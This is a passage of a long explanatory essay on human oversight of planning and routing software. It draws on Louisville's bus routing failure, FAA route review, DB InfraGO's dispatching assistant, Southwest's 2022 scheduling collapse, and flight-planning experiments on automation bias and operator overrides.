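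The driver shortage was real, but the district may have made it harder to solve by planning for too many passengers. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout the result of sprawling central office* reports that managers told the public 67,000 students rode the buses, while state data showed about 50,000 in 2022–23. AlphaRoute did not ask for ridership figures until June, after the start times had been fixed. The auditors believe it then received a list of every student eligible for a seat, which would lead an optimiser to provide seats for thousands of children who never board.

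AlphaRoute has denied that it used AI. It told the school board that its start times came from algorithms and mathematical modelling, which fits a conventional optimiser. The faults the auditors describe, missing students and doubtful loading times, will spoil the results of any routing software, whether or not it uses AI.

### Time, authority and something to fall back on

Parents in Boston could tell from a single number, such as a 7:15 start time, how the plan would affect their mornings. Bus routes are much harder to judge. Seeing what was wrong with Louisville's required knowledge of the local roads and schools, and the coordinators who had it did not receive a finished version until a week before the district published the routes.

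More time might not have been enough, because the coordinators could change individual routes but had no power to stop the plan. Drivers and principals could only report their concerns to managers. The managers who could have postponed the opening had the list of 70 schools but went ahead. In Boston, by contrast, the protest reached a superintendent who was able and willing to withdraw the new hours.

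Boston could also reject its new schedule more easily, because the old start times still worked. Louisville could not return to 770 routes with fewer than 600 drivers. Once the final routes had arrived, its most realistic option was to open late. It ended up closing schools for about a week anyway, and used the time to shorten some routes and let drivers practise them. If it had taken that week before 9 August, children would probably have missed a similar amount of teaching but avoided the disruption of the first day.

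The earlier challenge in Boston does not fully explain why the city avoided Louisville's problems, because the two disputes were about different things. Boston's parents mostly objected to the schedule's goals, while Louisville's staff objected to routes they thought would not work. Because Boston never tried its new hours, nobody knows how well the buses would have kept to them. The protests showed that the schedule was unpopular, but it could still have been better for most students.

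Louisville also began three reforms on the same day, so no comparison can separate the effect of the new routes from that of the new start times or school choice. Both cities drew attention because their plans failed in public. A district where a coordinator quietly corrects a bad route, or where the optimiser's plan simply works, is unlikely to commission an audit, so these two cases can't be used to estimate how often review catches a bad plan.

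Louisville could have learned more before committing the whole district. In March 2022, managers told the board that they would move a small number of schools to a later start that August. Within months they dropped the idea and chose to change everything at once in 2023. Moving even a few schools first would have let drivers time the stops for a year and shown whether a child takes five seconds or ten to board.

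## At what point can an operator still change or stop a plan?

An operator can change or stop a plan only between its arrival and the commit point, and making the change takes up part of that time. If the bakery's dispatcher gets the plan thirty minutes before loading and needs ten minutes to produce a new one and tell the loaders, she has twenty minutes to find a fault. Louisville's route coordinators had a week before publication to find and fix faults in the plan for a whole city's buses.

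The time available ranges from months for a timetable to seconds for a ride request. Firms differ, but these are typical arrangements.

| Plan | Time for review | Who can object | Commit point | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Months | Planners, staff representatives, passengers if the operator consults them | Publication, when people start to plan around it | The draft takes effect |
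| Crew roster | Weeks | Roster planners, crew and their unions | Publication of the roster | The duties stand |
| Air traffic flow | Up to seven days | Traffic managers and airline dispatchers | Departure | The route already on file stands |
| Delivery routes | Hours | Dispatcher, depot manager, drivers | Loading | Under review by exception, the vans leave |
| Train order | Minutes | Train dispatcher and signal setter | The last junction where one train can pass another | The trains keep their existing order |
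| Ride or courier matching | Seconds | The driver or courier, who may decline | Acceptance of the job | The software offers the job to someone else |

Early decisions limit later ones. In air traffic, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe strategic planning that starts months or years before a flight, pre-tactical planning in the last days and hours, and tactical control during the flight. A tactical controller can send an aircraft round a busy area but cannot add a runway at the airport. Similarly, a train dispatcher with ten minutes to act cannot restore slack that a planner removed from the timetable months earlier, so anyone who wants to keep that slack has to persuade the planner while the timetable is being written.

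The last column matters most when operators are busy, because they may then give no answer at all.

### Consent and exception on American air routes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has tried both review by consent and review by exception to decide flight routes. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) traces what happened in a set of case studies by university and NASA researchers. Before 1992, FAA traffic managers mostly told airlines which routes to use. The airlines' dispatchers knew more about fuel and costs but had no regular way to propose better routes.

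From 1992, an airline could ask to fly a different route from the one the FAA had chosen. A specialist at the FAA's command centre checked each request with traffic managers in the regions concerned, and the FAA's route stood unless the specialist approved the request. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year, and the FAA approved 75% of them. The airline estimated that this saved about 13.4 million pounds of fuel, or roughly 1,170 pounds per approved request. Under review by exception, the roughly 3,800 routes that the FAA refused would have gone ahead unless someone had stopped them.

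Airline staff also learned from the requests which routes were congested at which hours, and the FAA began to approve some regular requests automatically. But every request took staff time at the airline and the FAA, and the airlines thought the traffic managers were sometimes too cautious.

In 1995, the FAA switched to review by exception. Airlines could file the routes they preferred, within certain limits. Traffic managers watched for problems and suspended the programme in parts of the country during severe weather, and controllers could still reroute a flight in the air. This made many conversations unnecessary, but dispatchers had relied on them to find out where the bottlenecks were, and one compared planning under the new rules to "shooting ducks in the dark".

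Smith and colleagues examined five months of fuel records from one airline, which had filed its own choice of route 21,334 times. The airline predicted a total saving of 17.7 million pounds of fuel. Of 267 regular flights with at least 20 records each, 94 routinely burned more than predicted. On average, chance alone would account for at most about 13. Around a fifth of the 94 would have burned less fuel on the FAA's route. For example, a flight from Dallas to Orange County, California, should have saved 759 pounds of fuel but used 254 pounds more.

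Some of this gap may come from errors in the predictions. The researchers acknowledge that the fuel model could have been inaccurate for some flights. The optimiser's curse would also contribute to the gap, because the airline chose routes for their low predicted fuel use.

In the summer of 1996, four students followed flights from Los Angeles to Dallas. The airline often filed a route north of the restricted airspace at White Sands. When too many aircraft were heading that way for the midday rush, controllers moved some to the southern route, which the FAA would have assigned originally. At one departure time, controllers moved 16 of the 23 flights that had filed the northern route. The airline had expected those 16 to burn 3.5% less fuel than on the FAA's route, but they burned 0.4% more. The FAA could still object to the airline's choice, but it did so after take-off, when much of the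 benefit had gone.

The airlines also had no routine way to learn from these changes. In April 1998, one airline flew a morning flight from Chicago to Atlanta 21 times and filed the same route each time. On average, the flight burned 20% more fuel than the basic estimate, and 43% of the time it had to wait in the air before landing.

This does not prove that review by consent saved more fuel, because the 13.4 million pounds was an estimate that was not compared with the fuel those flights actually burned. Smith and colleagues would keep review by exception for routine planning, but give airlines regular reports on where problems occur with their routes. For decisions close to departure, they suggest that the dispatcher approve several routes in advance. A traffic manager, who can see the current traffic, could then choose one with the crew's agreement.

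Under the proposal, the FAA would still make the decision when airlines compete for something scarce. If a storm reduces the number of landings an airport can handle, the FAA limits the landing slots, but each airline decides which of its flights use its slots.

### A detour that came undone

In another case study, an operator changed a plan in time but still lost the benefit. A Boeing 727 was flying from Dallas to Miami as a line of thunderstorms moved down Florida. The airline's dispatcher recommended a detour along the east coast, ahead of the storm. The captain agreed, and air traffic control approved the new route. Then the next controller refused the detour because of heavy traffic and sent the aircraft back to the west coast.

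The captain did not tell the dispatcher. The storm reached Miami and closed the airport while the aircraft was circling. Every other airport the aircraft could use was either closed or on the other side of the storm. The captain called the dispatcher only then. The aircraft was now low on fuel, so the crew flew through the storm in very heavy turbulence and landed at Miami. Nobody was seriously injured.

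The dispatcher was responsible for about 30 other flights and thought he had dealt with this one. The storm moved as he had predicted, so nothing in the weather prompted him to check the flight again. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu (2001), in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System*, add that the controller had no data on the weather in southern Florida. The captain and the controller could change the route, but the dispatcher, who could see the danger, did not know they had changed it.

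One remedy is to show crews the wider weather picture. Another is software that alerts the dispatcher when a flight leaves its agreed route. The 1999 report warns that dispatchers might come to depend on such alerts, and that a crew's failure to make a necessary change would be harder for software to detect.

### A German train dispatcher's twenty minutes

Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe a system that leaves people much less time to change or stop a plan. DB InfraGO manages Germany's rail infrastructure and is piloting the assistant in six areas with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day.

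1. The program takes a snapshot of the traffic, including the trains' positions, the routes already set for them and any closed tracks. It then works out the possible routes and speeds for each train.
2. An optimiser searches for the plan with the least total delay at customer stops, taking train priorities into account. It has 60 seconds. To save time, the program gives it hints, including parts of the previous plan and speeds predicted by a learned model.
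3. The program goes on only if the optimiser has proved that its plan is within 10% of the best possible score. For example, a plan with a score of 100 passes if the optimiser has shown that no plan can score below 90.
4. The program compares the plan with the current traffic, because trains have moved since the snapshot, and tries to follow the plan as closely as the new situation allows.
5. The dispatcher sees recommended changes of train order, track or line, with the trains involved, the location and the time left to act.

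The plan usually covers the next 20 minutes, since too much can change over a longer period. DB InfraGO chose this method partly because it must treat train companies equally. A proven limit on how far a plan is from the optimum is easier to defend than a learned model's unexplained choice.

The recommendation has no effect until the dispatcher acts on it. It appears in a separate window, so the dispatcher must read it, find the same trains in the main control system and decide whether the change makes sense. If it does, the dispatcher telephones the signal setter, who is responsible for the signals in a smaller area and carries out the change.

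Suppose one train should overtake another in six minutes, and the signal setter must act two minutes before that. If the optimiser takes one minute and the telephone call takes another, the dispatcher has two minutes to judge the recommendation. If three such recommendations arrive together, the calls take up the three minutes left after the optimiser runs, and the dispatcher has no time to judge any of them.

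A recommendation takes effect only if the dispatcher accepts it, so when the dispatcher does nothing, the trains keep their existing order. This protects the railway from bad recommendations but also wastes good ones. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations go unused especially when there are many conflicts and the dispatcher is under stress, which is when DB InfraGO most wants the assistant to help.

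The company plans to build the assistant into a new control system. A dispatcher will click on a warning symbol, see the recommended change and its effects, and accept or reject the change. If accepted, it will go to the signal setter's screen, where the signal setter can also reject it. The two will need to talk only if they disagree, which removes most of the telephone calls while still letting either of them stop a change. However, agreeing will be quicker than objecting, which may tempt a busy signal setter to let a doubtful change through.

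Both authors work for DB InfraGO. They report much positive feedback and some criticism, but no acceptance rate. Dispatchers can anonymously rate each recommendation with a thumbs up or down, but the paper gives no totals for these ratings.

Dispatchers also have good reasons to refuse some recommendations. The model leaves out conflicts over crews and rolling stock, partly because the data are unavailable, so it may delay a train whose driver is due to drive another next. It also optimises each area separately. Neighbouring areas exchange results, but the combined plan may not be the best for the whole network.

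### When Southwest's schedulers took over

A German dispatcher who ignores the assistant can carry on as before. At Southwest Airlines in December 2022, schedulers had to take over when crew-recovery software could not keep up, but they also fell behind. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights between 21 December and 2 January, affecting over two million passengers.

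In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson (2023), explained the failure to the US Senate. A winter storm had stopped almost all Southwest flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its flight crews are based. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights, so a crew that could not start left later flights in other cities without a crew. As communication between departments broke down, staff cancelled flights shortly before departure instead of in planned batches, and each cancellation changed more crews' schedules.

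Schedulers could not process the changes fast enough, and without current crew schedules, the software could not reassign people to the flights that needed them. Watterson maintained that the software "didn't stop working".

Suppose schedulers can process 40 changes an hour but 60 arrive. After five hours, they will have a backlog of 100 changes, and a new one will take two and a half hours to reach the records. An optimiser that uses those records will assign crews who have already left or run out of legal working hours. Schedulers can clear the backlog by working faster only if they process more than 60 changes an hour. Otherwise, the number of new changes has to fall. If it falls to 20 an hour, the backlog will clear in another five hours.

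In testimony with the same title, Casey Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, described the schedulers' attempt to work by hand. On 26 December, the company told staff in a message that schedulers were matching crews to aircraft with pencil and paper. Crews spent hours on hold trying to reach them. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* quotes a message from an employee who was ordered not to walk over and talk to the schedulers because they were so far behind.

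Southwest still had pilots and aircraft. According to Murray, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers, and the airline flew 517 empty flights, many of them on routes it had cancelled. The schedulers lacked reliable information about where everyone was and could not gather it by telephone while the schedule kept changing.

On 26 December, managers decided to cancel two-thirds of Southwest's flights for the next three days. This gave the airline time to move crews and aircraft into position, and it returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems. People could therefore stop the plan, although they could not do the optimiser's work. But they stopped it late. According to Murray's timeline, schedulers were already telling dispatchers over 24 and 25 December that they could take no more inquiries.

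Murray also criticises how managers chose which flights to cancel. They cancelled flights that appeared to have no crew, but he says very few of those flights lacked a captain and a first officer. The cancellations then separated more crews from their aircraft.

Watterson and Murray disagree about the cause, and each had a stake in the answer. In the hearing transcript published by U.S. Senator Maria Cantwell (2023), Watterson calls weak winter preparation the root cause and says that a software fix will go live the next day. Murray blames outdated scheduling practices, which the union had been warning about since 2014. He points out that other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble. A separate Southwest program for rearranging aircraft also took too little account of crews, so its plans could conflict with those of the crew software.

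The Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for late refunds, late flight notifications and poor customer service. It made no finding about the crew software, so it did not settle the dispute. Southwest admitted no violation, and the department also closed an investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) waived the last $11 million of Southwest's penalty in return for improvements the airline had made. Southwest had invested $112.4 million in its operations control centre, including new optimisers for aircraft and crew recovery. Among the ten largest US airlines, it had risen from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for completing its flights. The department credits the investment, but Southwest had spent more than $1 billion on its operations overall, so the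 effect of the optimisers is hard to isolate. The rankings also don't show whether schedulers could now cope if the software fell behind in another storm.

### What dispatch agents leave to people

Companies selling dispatch agents in 2026 promise to reduce the number of people who could take over from the software. Maritime Logistics Professional's *FarEye Launches PILOT Agentic AI Dispatcher* (2026) describes a product with 11 agents that plan routes, manage driver rosters, check delivery data and reschedule failed deliveries. The software makes routine decisions, and dispatchers keep control of "high-risk exceptions".

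FarEye claims that its customers have cut dispatcher hours by 95% and need three to five times fewer dispatchers at each hub, but it has published no method for these figures. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if a hub keeps a fifth to a third of its dispatchers but only 5% of the hours, each remaining dispatcher has work for only 15% to 25% of the week. The 95% may cover only certain tasks, or the dispatchers may have other duties.

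For routine decisions, this is review by exception with an extra filter, because the software also selects the cases a person sees. A dispatcher can stop a bad route that the software has classed as routine only if the dispatcher can open the routine plans and has time to do so. The announcement does not define a high-risk exception. If the bakery used such a product, the software might class an early visit to café D as routine every morning that it had the wrong opening time.

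### What makes the power to stop a plan real

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Their framework, which they have applied to air traffic control and three other fields, separates monitoring a system from intervening in it. Overseers must receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. On the Miami flight, the dispatcher had the skill and the weather data, but news of the controller's refusal did not reach him.

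A firm can check whether staff have enough time to change a plan by timing a whole intervention, from the plan's arrival to the last telephone call. If the intervention takes longer than the time before the commit point, people must make some decisions earlier. Airline dispatchers could approve alternative routes before departure, as Smith and colleagues suggest. In ride matching, nobody can review each match in a few seconds, so the operator has to set the rules beforehand and be able to suspend the system when it goes wrong.

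The person who can see the fault also needs the authority to stop the plan, or a quick way to reach someone who has it. Louisville's coordinators lacked that authority. Airline captains and dispatchers are in a stronger position because the law gives them a veto.

Stopping a plan is useful only if there is a workable alternative, as there was in Boston. A German dispatcher can fall back on the existing train order, but Southwest had to improvise a smaller schedule during the crisis. It has since strengthened a dashboard that warns managers when operations approach preset limits, and organised extra staff to help with crew recovery at the first sign of a backlog. A hub that has dismissed most of its dispatchers would struggle to assemble such a team.

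Finally, people must be able to change or stop a plan without being punished for it. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly rather than checking it carefully. Managers can also discourage objections by blaming the people who make them. A pilot who reports fatigue is stopping one small part of the plan, usually for a good reason. But during Southwest's disruption, according to Murray, a vice president sent a memo that blamed pilots' sick calls and fatigue rates, among other things.

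DB InfraGO's anonymous ratings let dispatchers criticise recommendations safely, but do not protect a dispatcher who makes a train late by rejecting one. Everyone can see that delay, but any worse delay the dispatcher prevented goes unrecorded. If managers judge dispatchers by punctuality, they need to record the reason for each override alongside the minutes lost.

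## Do operators notice when the optimiser's recommendation is bad?

An operator with the time and authority to stop a plan must still notice that something is wrong with it. In a flight-planning experiment published in 1994, a computer recommended a poor route to each of ten airline pilots. Six rejected it and four accepted it. Nine of the ten had worked out more than one kind of route in detail, so at least three of the four who accepted the poor route had looked closely at another kind first.

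### Thirty pilots and three versions of one tool

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot sat at a computer with a weather map and decided whether to change the route of a flight already in the air. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the planning tool.

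- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points. The program then filled in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Route on request.** The pilot could also enter the worst turbulence and rain he would accept, and the program returned the shortest route within those limits.
- **Automatic route.** The pilot had all the same tools, but each case opened with a recommended route on the screen. The program had chosen it to avoid all forecast turbulence and rain.

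All three versions gave pilots access to the same weather data, for the present and one hour ahead, and let them compare up to four routes. The pilots spent half of each three-hour session on training, then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice.

| Case | Choice | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
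|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago | The program's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A route other than the efficient northern one | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The shorter route, north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Cases 1, 2 and 4, every route the pilots chose was acceptable, although some used more fuel than necessary. Layton and colleagues chose Case 3 because the program's automatic recommendation was poor.

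### A gap between two storms

In Case 3, thunderstorms were scattered across a large area between Cheyenne and San Antonio. Some rose to 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The program recommended an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown and merged.

The optimiser produced this route because it treated the forecast as certain, and so counted a gap between storms on the forecast map as clear air. When a pilot relaxed the safety limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the program returned a better, safer route to the west.

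*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same 30 pilots, lists forecast uncertainty among the things a full description of the problem should contain. The program's model left it out, and the researchers wanted to see whether pilots would make up for the omission.

One pilot in the automatic group compared the recommended route with the original on fuel, time and turbulence before opening any weather map. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet along its last third. He took the recommendation instead. Afterwards, he told the researchers he would prefer the western route.

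Several others in his group reasoned in the same way. They ruled out the western route because of turbulence, saw no third option, and were left with the eastern route, which the program had recommended at the start. They showed no sign of asking what would happen on that route if the forecast was slightly wrong, so in effect they held the western route to a test they never applied to the recommended one.

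A pilot in the on-request group handled the same problem better. He set the strictest limits, received the eastern route, and then sketched a western one. That route also had moderate turbulence near the end, but he planned to fly that part at a higher altitude. He compared two western routes against the weather's movement, chose one, and noted that he might have to change it later.

Examining more alternatives was not enough to keep pilots from choosing the poor route. In Case 3, nine pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. The pilots had to weigh storms, turbulence, fuel and time, but some based their decision on turbulence alone.

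The same habit led one pilot to choose the eastern route, though he had received no recommendation. He was sketching the route himself and decided only where to go next. From Pueblo he chose Amarillo because it was farther from a storm than the alternative, and from Amarillo he chose Wichita Falls. By then he was committed to the east without having compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

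### How much ten pilots per group can show

Smith and colleagues state in their NASA report that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but this compares four pilots with one.

If five of the 20 pilots in the automatic and sketching groups would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used, a random division into two groups of ten would split those five 4–1 or 5–0 about 30% of the time. This figure comes from a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, and researchers usually look for a result below 5%. Combining the two groups that could receive routes from the program, in which seven of 20 pilots chose poorly, and comparing them with the sketching group gives 21%.

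A larger effect may exist, but the experiment was too small to establish it. If the true acceptance rates were 10% and 40%, researchers would need about 32 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four acceptances out of ten are also compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%.

The figure for the on-request group is not a rate of accepting bad advice, because pilots who allowed light turbulence and rain received the western route and so had no poor recommendation to reject. The automatic group was the only one in which the program recommended the eastern route to all ten pilots.

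The nine sketching pilots who avoided the eastern route did not all find a good one either. One flew all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route required. Two others each made six attempts before settling on a route, which a crew may not have time to do in bad weather.

### What pilots lose without a recommendation

Case 2 shows that pilots can choose a worse route when they plan alone. A line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, and pilots could fly round either end. The southern storm looked smaller on the map, but the southern route had a headwind and the northern one a tailwind. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had not opened the wind map.

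Nineteen of the 20 pilots with the other versions went north, as the program recommended. The evidence for this benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm in Case 3. Fisher's exact test comparing the sketching pilots with the other 20 gives p = 0.03 here and p = 0.21 in Case 3.

However, many of those 19 chose the right route without seeing that the wind favoured it. Only three of the ten pilots in the on-request group opened the wind map. The program searched for the shortest acceptable route, which in this case also had the better wind. On a day when the shortest route faced a headwind, a pilot who considered no other route could have wasted fuel without realising it.

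The value of such recommendations depends on how often they are bad and how much damage a bad one does. Suppose each good recommendation saves as much as in Case 2. Without one, four pilots in ten waste 3% of their fuel, an average of 1.2% per flight. If one recommendation in 100 is bad, the other 99 together save about 1.2 flights' worth of fuel. The bad one raises the chance of a bad choice from 10% to 40%. The recommendations therefore do more good than harm unless the damage from a bad choice exceeds about four flights' worth of fuel, since 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4.

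Bad delivery routes would rarely do that much harm, but flying into a thunderstorm could do far more. The calculation also treats rates from groups of ten as if they were exact. It probably makes the recommendations look too good, because the researchers expected Case 2 to mislead pilots who sketched alone.

Case 4 had no agreed right answer. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots commonly follow a rule of passing upwind of thunderstorms. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route. The version of the tool made no clear difference, and Layton and colleagues do not treat either choice as a mistake. A firm would misread decisions like these if it assumed that rejecting a recommendation always corrects an error, or that it always makes a good plan worse.

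### Why "overreliance" explains too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats automation bias as over-reliance on the system. Layton and colleagues accept that the program's recommendations influenced pilots, but consider "overreliance" a shallow label because it does not explain how.

The clearest example is Case 1, in which all 30 pilots went north of a storm. The program's route passed fairly close to it. Of the 20 pilots who could receive routes from the program, 18 took that one, while six of the ten sketching pilots stayed farther north. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 0.4% of the time, so this is much firmer evidence than the result of Case 3. All of these routes were reasonable, so nobody made a serious mistake, but the pilots' spoken comments show how the difference arose.

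1. A sketching pilot had to draw the route one leg at a time. At Dupree, in South Dakota, he had to choose between carrying on towards Redwood Falls and turning south-east towards Sioux Falls.
2. To make that choice, he zoomed in on the map around Dupree.
3. On the enlarged map he could see how close the Sioux Falls leg came to the forecast storm.
4. This led him to consider that the storm might move farther north than forecast, so he chose Redwood Falls.

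The pilots who received a finished route had no reason to stop at Dupree. Most looked at the national map, saw that the line stayed clear of the storm, checked the fuel and arrival time, and accepted the route. One said it gave him "a shorter flight plan and plenty of fuel at arrival", but did not mention that the forecast could be wrong.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If pilots trust the program too much, an airline might tell them to be more sceptical and to look at more alternatives. Pilots in the automatic group already looked at more alternatives in Case 3, and four of them still chose the poor route. If the problem is that a finished route hides the decisions inside it, the program has to show pilots the risky ones. Layton and colleagues suggest that it could display the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. They had not tested this, and warn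 that pilots might overlook a better route that was not on the screen.

The sketching version did not solve the problem either. It prompted pilots to think about uncertainty near Dupree, but two of them left the original route later than they should have and burned extra fuel. In Case 3, building the route one leg at a time led the pilot using the sketching version towards Wichita Falls.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that automatic recommendations would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts. They admit that they did not realise this applied to Case 1 until they saw the sketching pilots choose wider detours. A designer who checks only whether the recommended route is reasonable may therefore miss what operators stop considering once they have a recommendation.

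This also makes automation bias harder to recognise than in the bakery example, where the dispatcher had D's opening hours on the wall and ignored them. The pilot who rejected the western route had consulted the turbulence forecast, compared fuel and time, and sketched an alternative. A manager who saw only a log of the pilot's clicks would have concluded that he had reviewed the recommendation thoroughly.

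### Airline dispatchers on the same cases

Layton, McCoy and colleagues ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, 1993). Smith, McCoy and Layton drew on results from both groups, 57 people in all (*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, 1997).

They conclude that a recommendation shown early, while the person is still working out the problem, significantly affects how that person understands the situation and judges the alternatives. If the recommendation is poor, it can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

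This matters because, as the 1997 paper points out, designers usually deal with brittle software by having a person make the final decision. Suppose a program recommends a poor route on one flight in 100, and a pilot planning alone in the same weather would choose that route one time in ten. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the pilot will accept the poor route on one flight in 1,000. But if seeing the recommendation raises the pilot's rate to four in ten, as the Case 3 figures suggest, the pilot will accept it on one flight in 250. The pilot still rejects most of the poor routes, but the review works as well as the first calculation implies only if the pilot's judgement is independent of the program's.

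The dispatcher study tested a second profession, which makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to pilots. But both groups used the same tool on the same four cases, so the finding about poor recommendations is still based largely on one storm over Texas.

### From the laboratory to the dispatch desk

Researchers disagree about how far experiments of this kind apply to experienced people at work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the lumberjack effect, named after the way taller trees fall harder. The more a system automates, the better people perform and the lower their workload while it works properly, but the worse they perform when it fails. This pattern comes from a meta-analysis of many experiments, most of which used people with no professional training in the task.

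Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the lumberjack effect in 2019 after a study of trained professionals in a realistic simulation did not show the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study was not a proper test. The flight-planning results, which came from experienced professional pilots, are consistent with the effect, since more automation helped in Case 2 and appeared to hurt in Case 3. But ten pilots per group were too few to establish the harm in Case 3.

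Several features of the experiment probably made a bad recommendation easier to catch than it would be at work. The instructions told pilots in the automatic group that they could accept the recommended route, keep the original or develop their own, which explicitly invited them to review it. Each pilot had one flight to think about, without the competing tasks that encourage complacency. One recommendation in four was poor, whereas an operator who has seen hundreds of good ones in a row has more reason to expect the next to be good.

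The order of the cases may have encouraged the pilots to trust the recommendations. Everyone in the automatic group saw two sound recommendations before the poor one, so the results cannot show whether the pilots would have examined the eastern route more sceptically if it had come first.

Layton and colleagues found no apparent link between a pilot's performance and his flying hours, type of flying experience or familiarity with computers. With so few pilots, only a strong link would have been detectable. All of them were also experienced professionals, and a trainee might have done worse than any of them.

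Accountability could improve or weaken operators' review of recommendations. The pilots in the experiment did not have to fly the routes they chose, and a captain with passengers on board might examine a route more carefully. But fear of blame for delays may discourage operators from rejecting a recommendation. Layton and colleagues did not vary what was at stake for the pilots, so their results do not show which effect is more likely.

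The question has become more pressing in aviation. Karen Kwon reports in Aerospace America that some airline dispatchers have a new AI tool for planning routes, which can search weather, congestion and other data faster than a person can. Faster searching would not have solved the problem in Case 3, where the pilots already had the data they needed and the program had searched it correctly, but its assumptions about the forecast were weak.

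Neither flight-planning experiment tested dispatchers of vans, buses or trains, whose work differs in ways that could make a bad plan easier or harder to notice. A pilot in Case 3 examined one route for one aircraft, with the storms drawn on the same map. A parcel depot's dispatcher may receive forty routes at once, but she may also know the customer, the street and the driver better than the pilots knew that storm. The pilots' figure of four in ten suggests that dispatchers could miss faults too, but her employer can't use it to predict how many.

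To estimate how often dispatchers notice bad plans, a supervisor could put known faults into draft plans, such as a visit before a customer opens or a van loaded beyond its limit, and record which ones dispatchers catch. The supervisor would remove the rest before the commit point. Ordinary records are little use for this, because it is hard to tell from them whether a day went badly because of a bad plan that everyone accepted or because of bad luck.

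The sample would have to be large. If dispatchers caught 12 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow that range to about 50% to 70%. The faults would also have to resemble the ones the optimiser produces. Dispatchers who easily spot an overloaded van may still accept a timetable that works only if the traffic forecast is exactly right, which is the kind of error that four of the ten pilots accepted.

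## Do operators' overrides make plans better or worse?

An operator who is right to reject a plan can still replace it with a worse one. In field experiments at two retailers, overrides helped in some conditions and hurt in others. A firm usually can't tell from its own records whether an override helped, because nobody runs the rejected plan. If the bakery's dispatcher replaces the 76-minute plan and the vans take 90 minutes, the log shows 90 minutes but not how long the optimiser's plan would have taken on the same wet roads.

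Operators also choose which plans to override, often those for difficult days. Suppose the optimiser's plan takes 80 minutes on an ordinary morning and 120 in snow. The dispatcher overrides it only in snow, when her own plan takes 105. Each override saves 15 minutes, but a manager who compared the average for overridden mornings (105 minutes) with the average for the others (80) would wrongly conclude that each override added 25 minutes.

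To get a fair comparison, researchers either ignore some overrides at random or estimate what the rejected plan would have achieved.

### Experiments that ignored overrides

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a 12-month randomised experiment on more than 30,000 products at an American car parts retailer. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer's software flagged poorly performing parts for removal from the shelves, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

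At a car parts retailer, stores that followed buyers' overrides of the software were 5.77% less profitable. But for parts that were new to the market, overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these parts, but the buyers could ask suppliers, who knew what car dealers were ordering for repairs under warranty. Most of the retailer's parts were older, and the software made better decisions for those.

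*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers' overrides improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and worsened them when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had badly designed incentives. By the same reasoning, a dispatcher's overrides are probably most valuable in a new delivery area, where the optimiser has no record of driving times.

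The fashion retailer Zalando also found good overrides among the bad ones. Its software sets discounts, which managers can override. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked these overrides.

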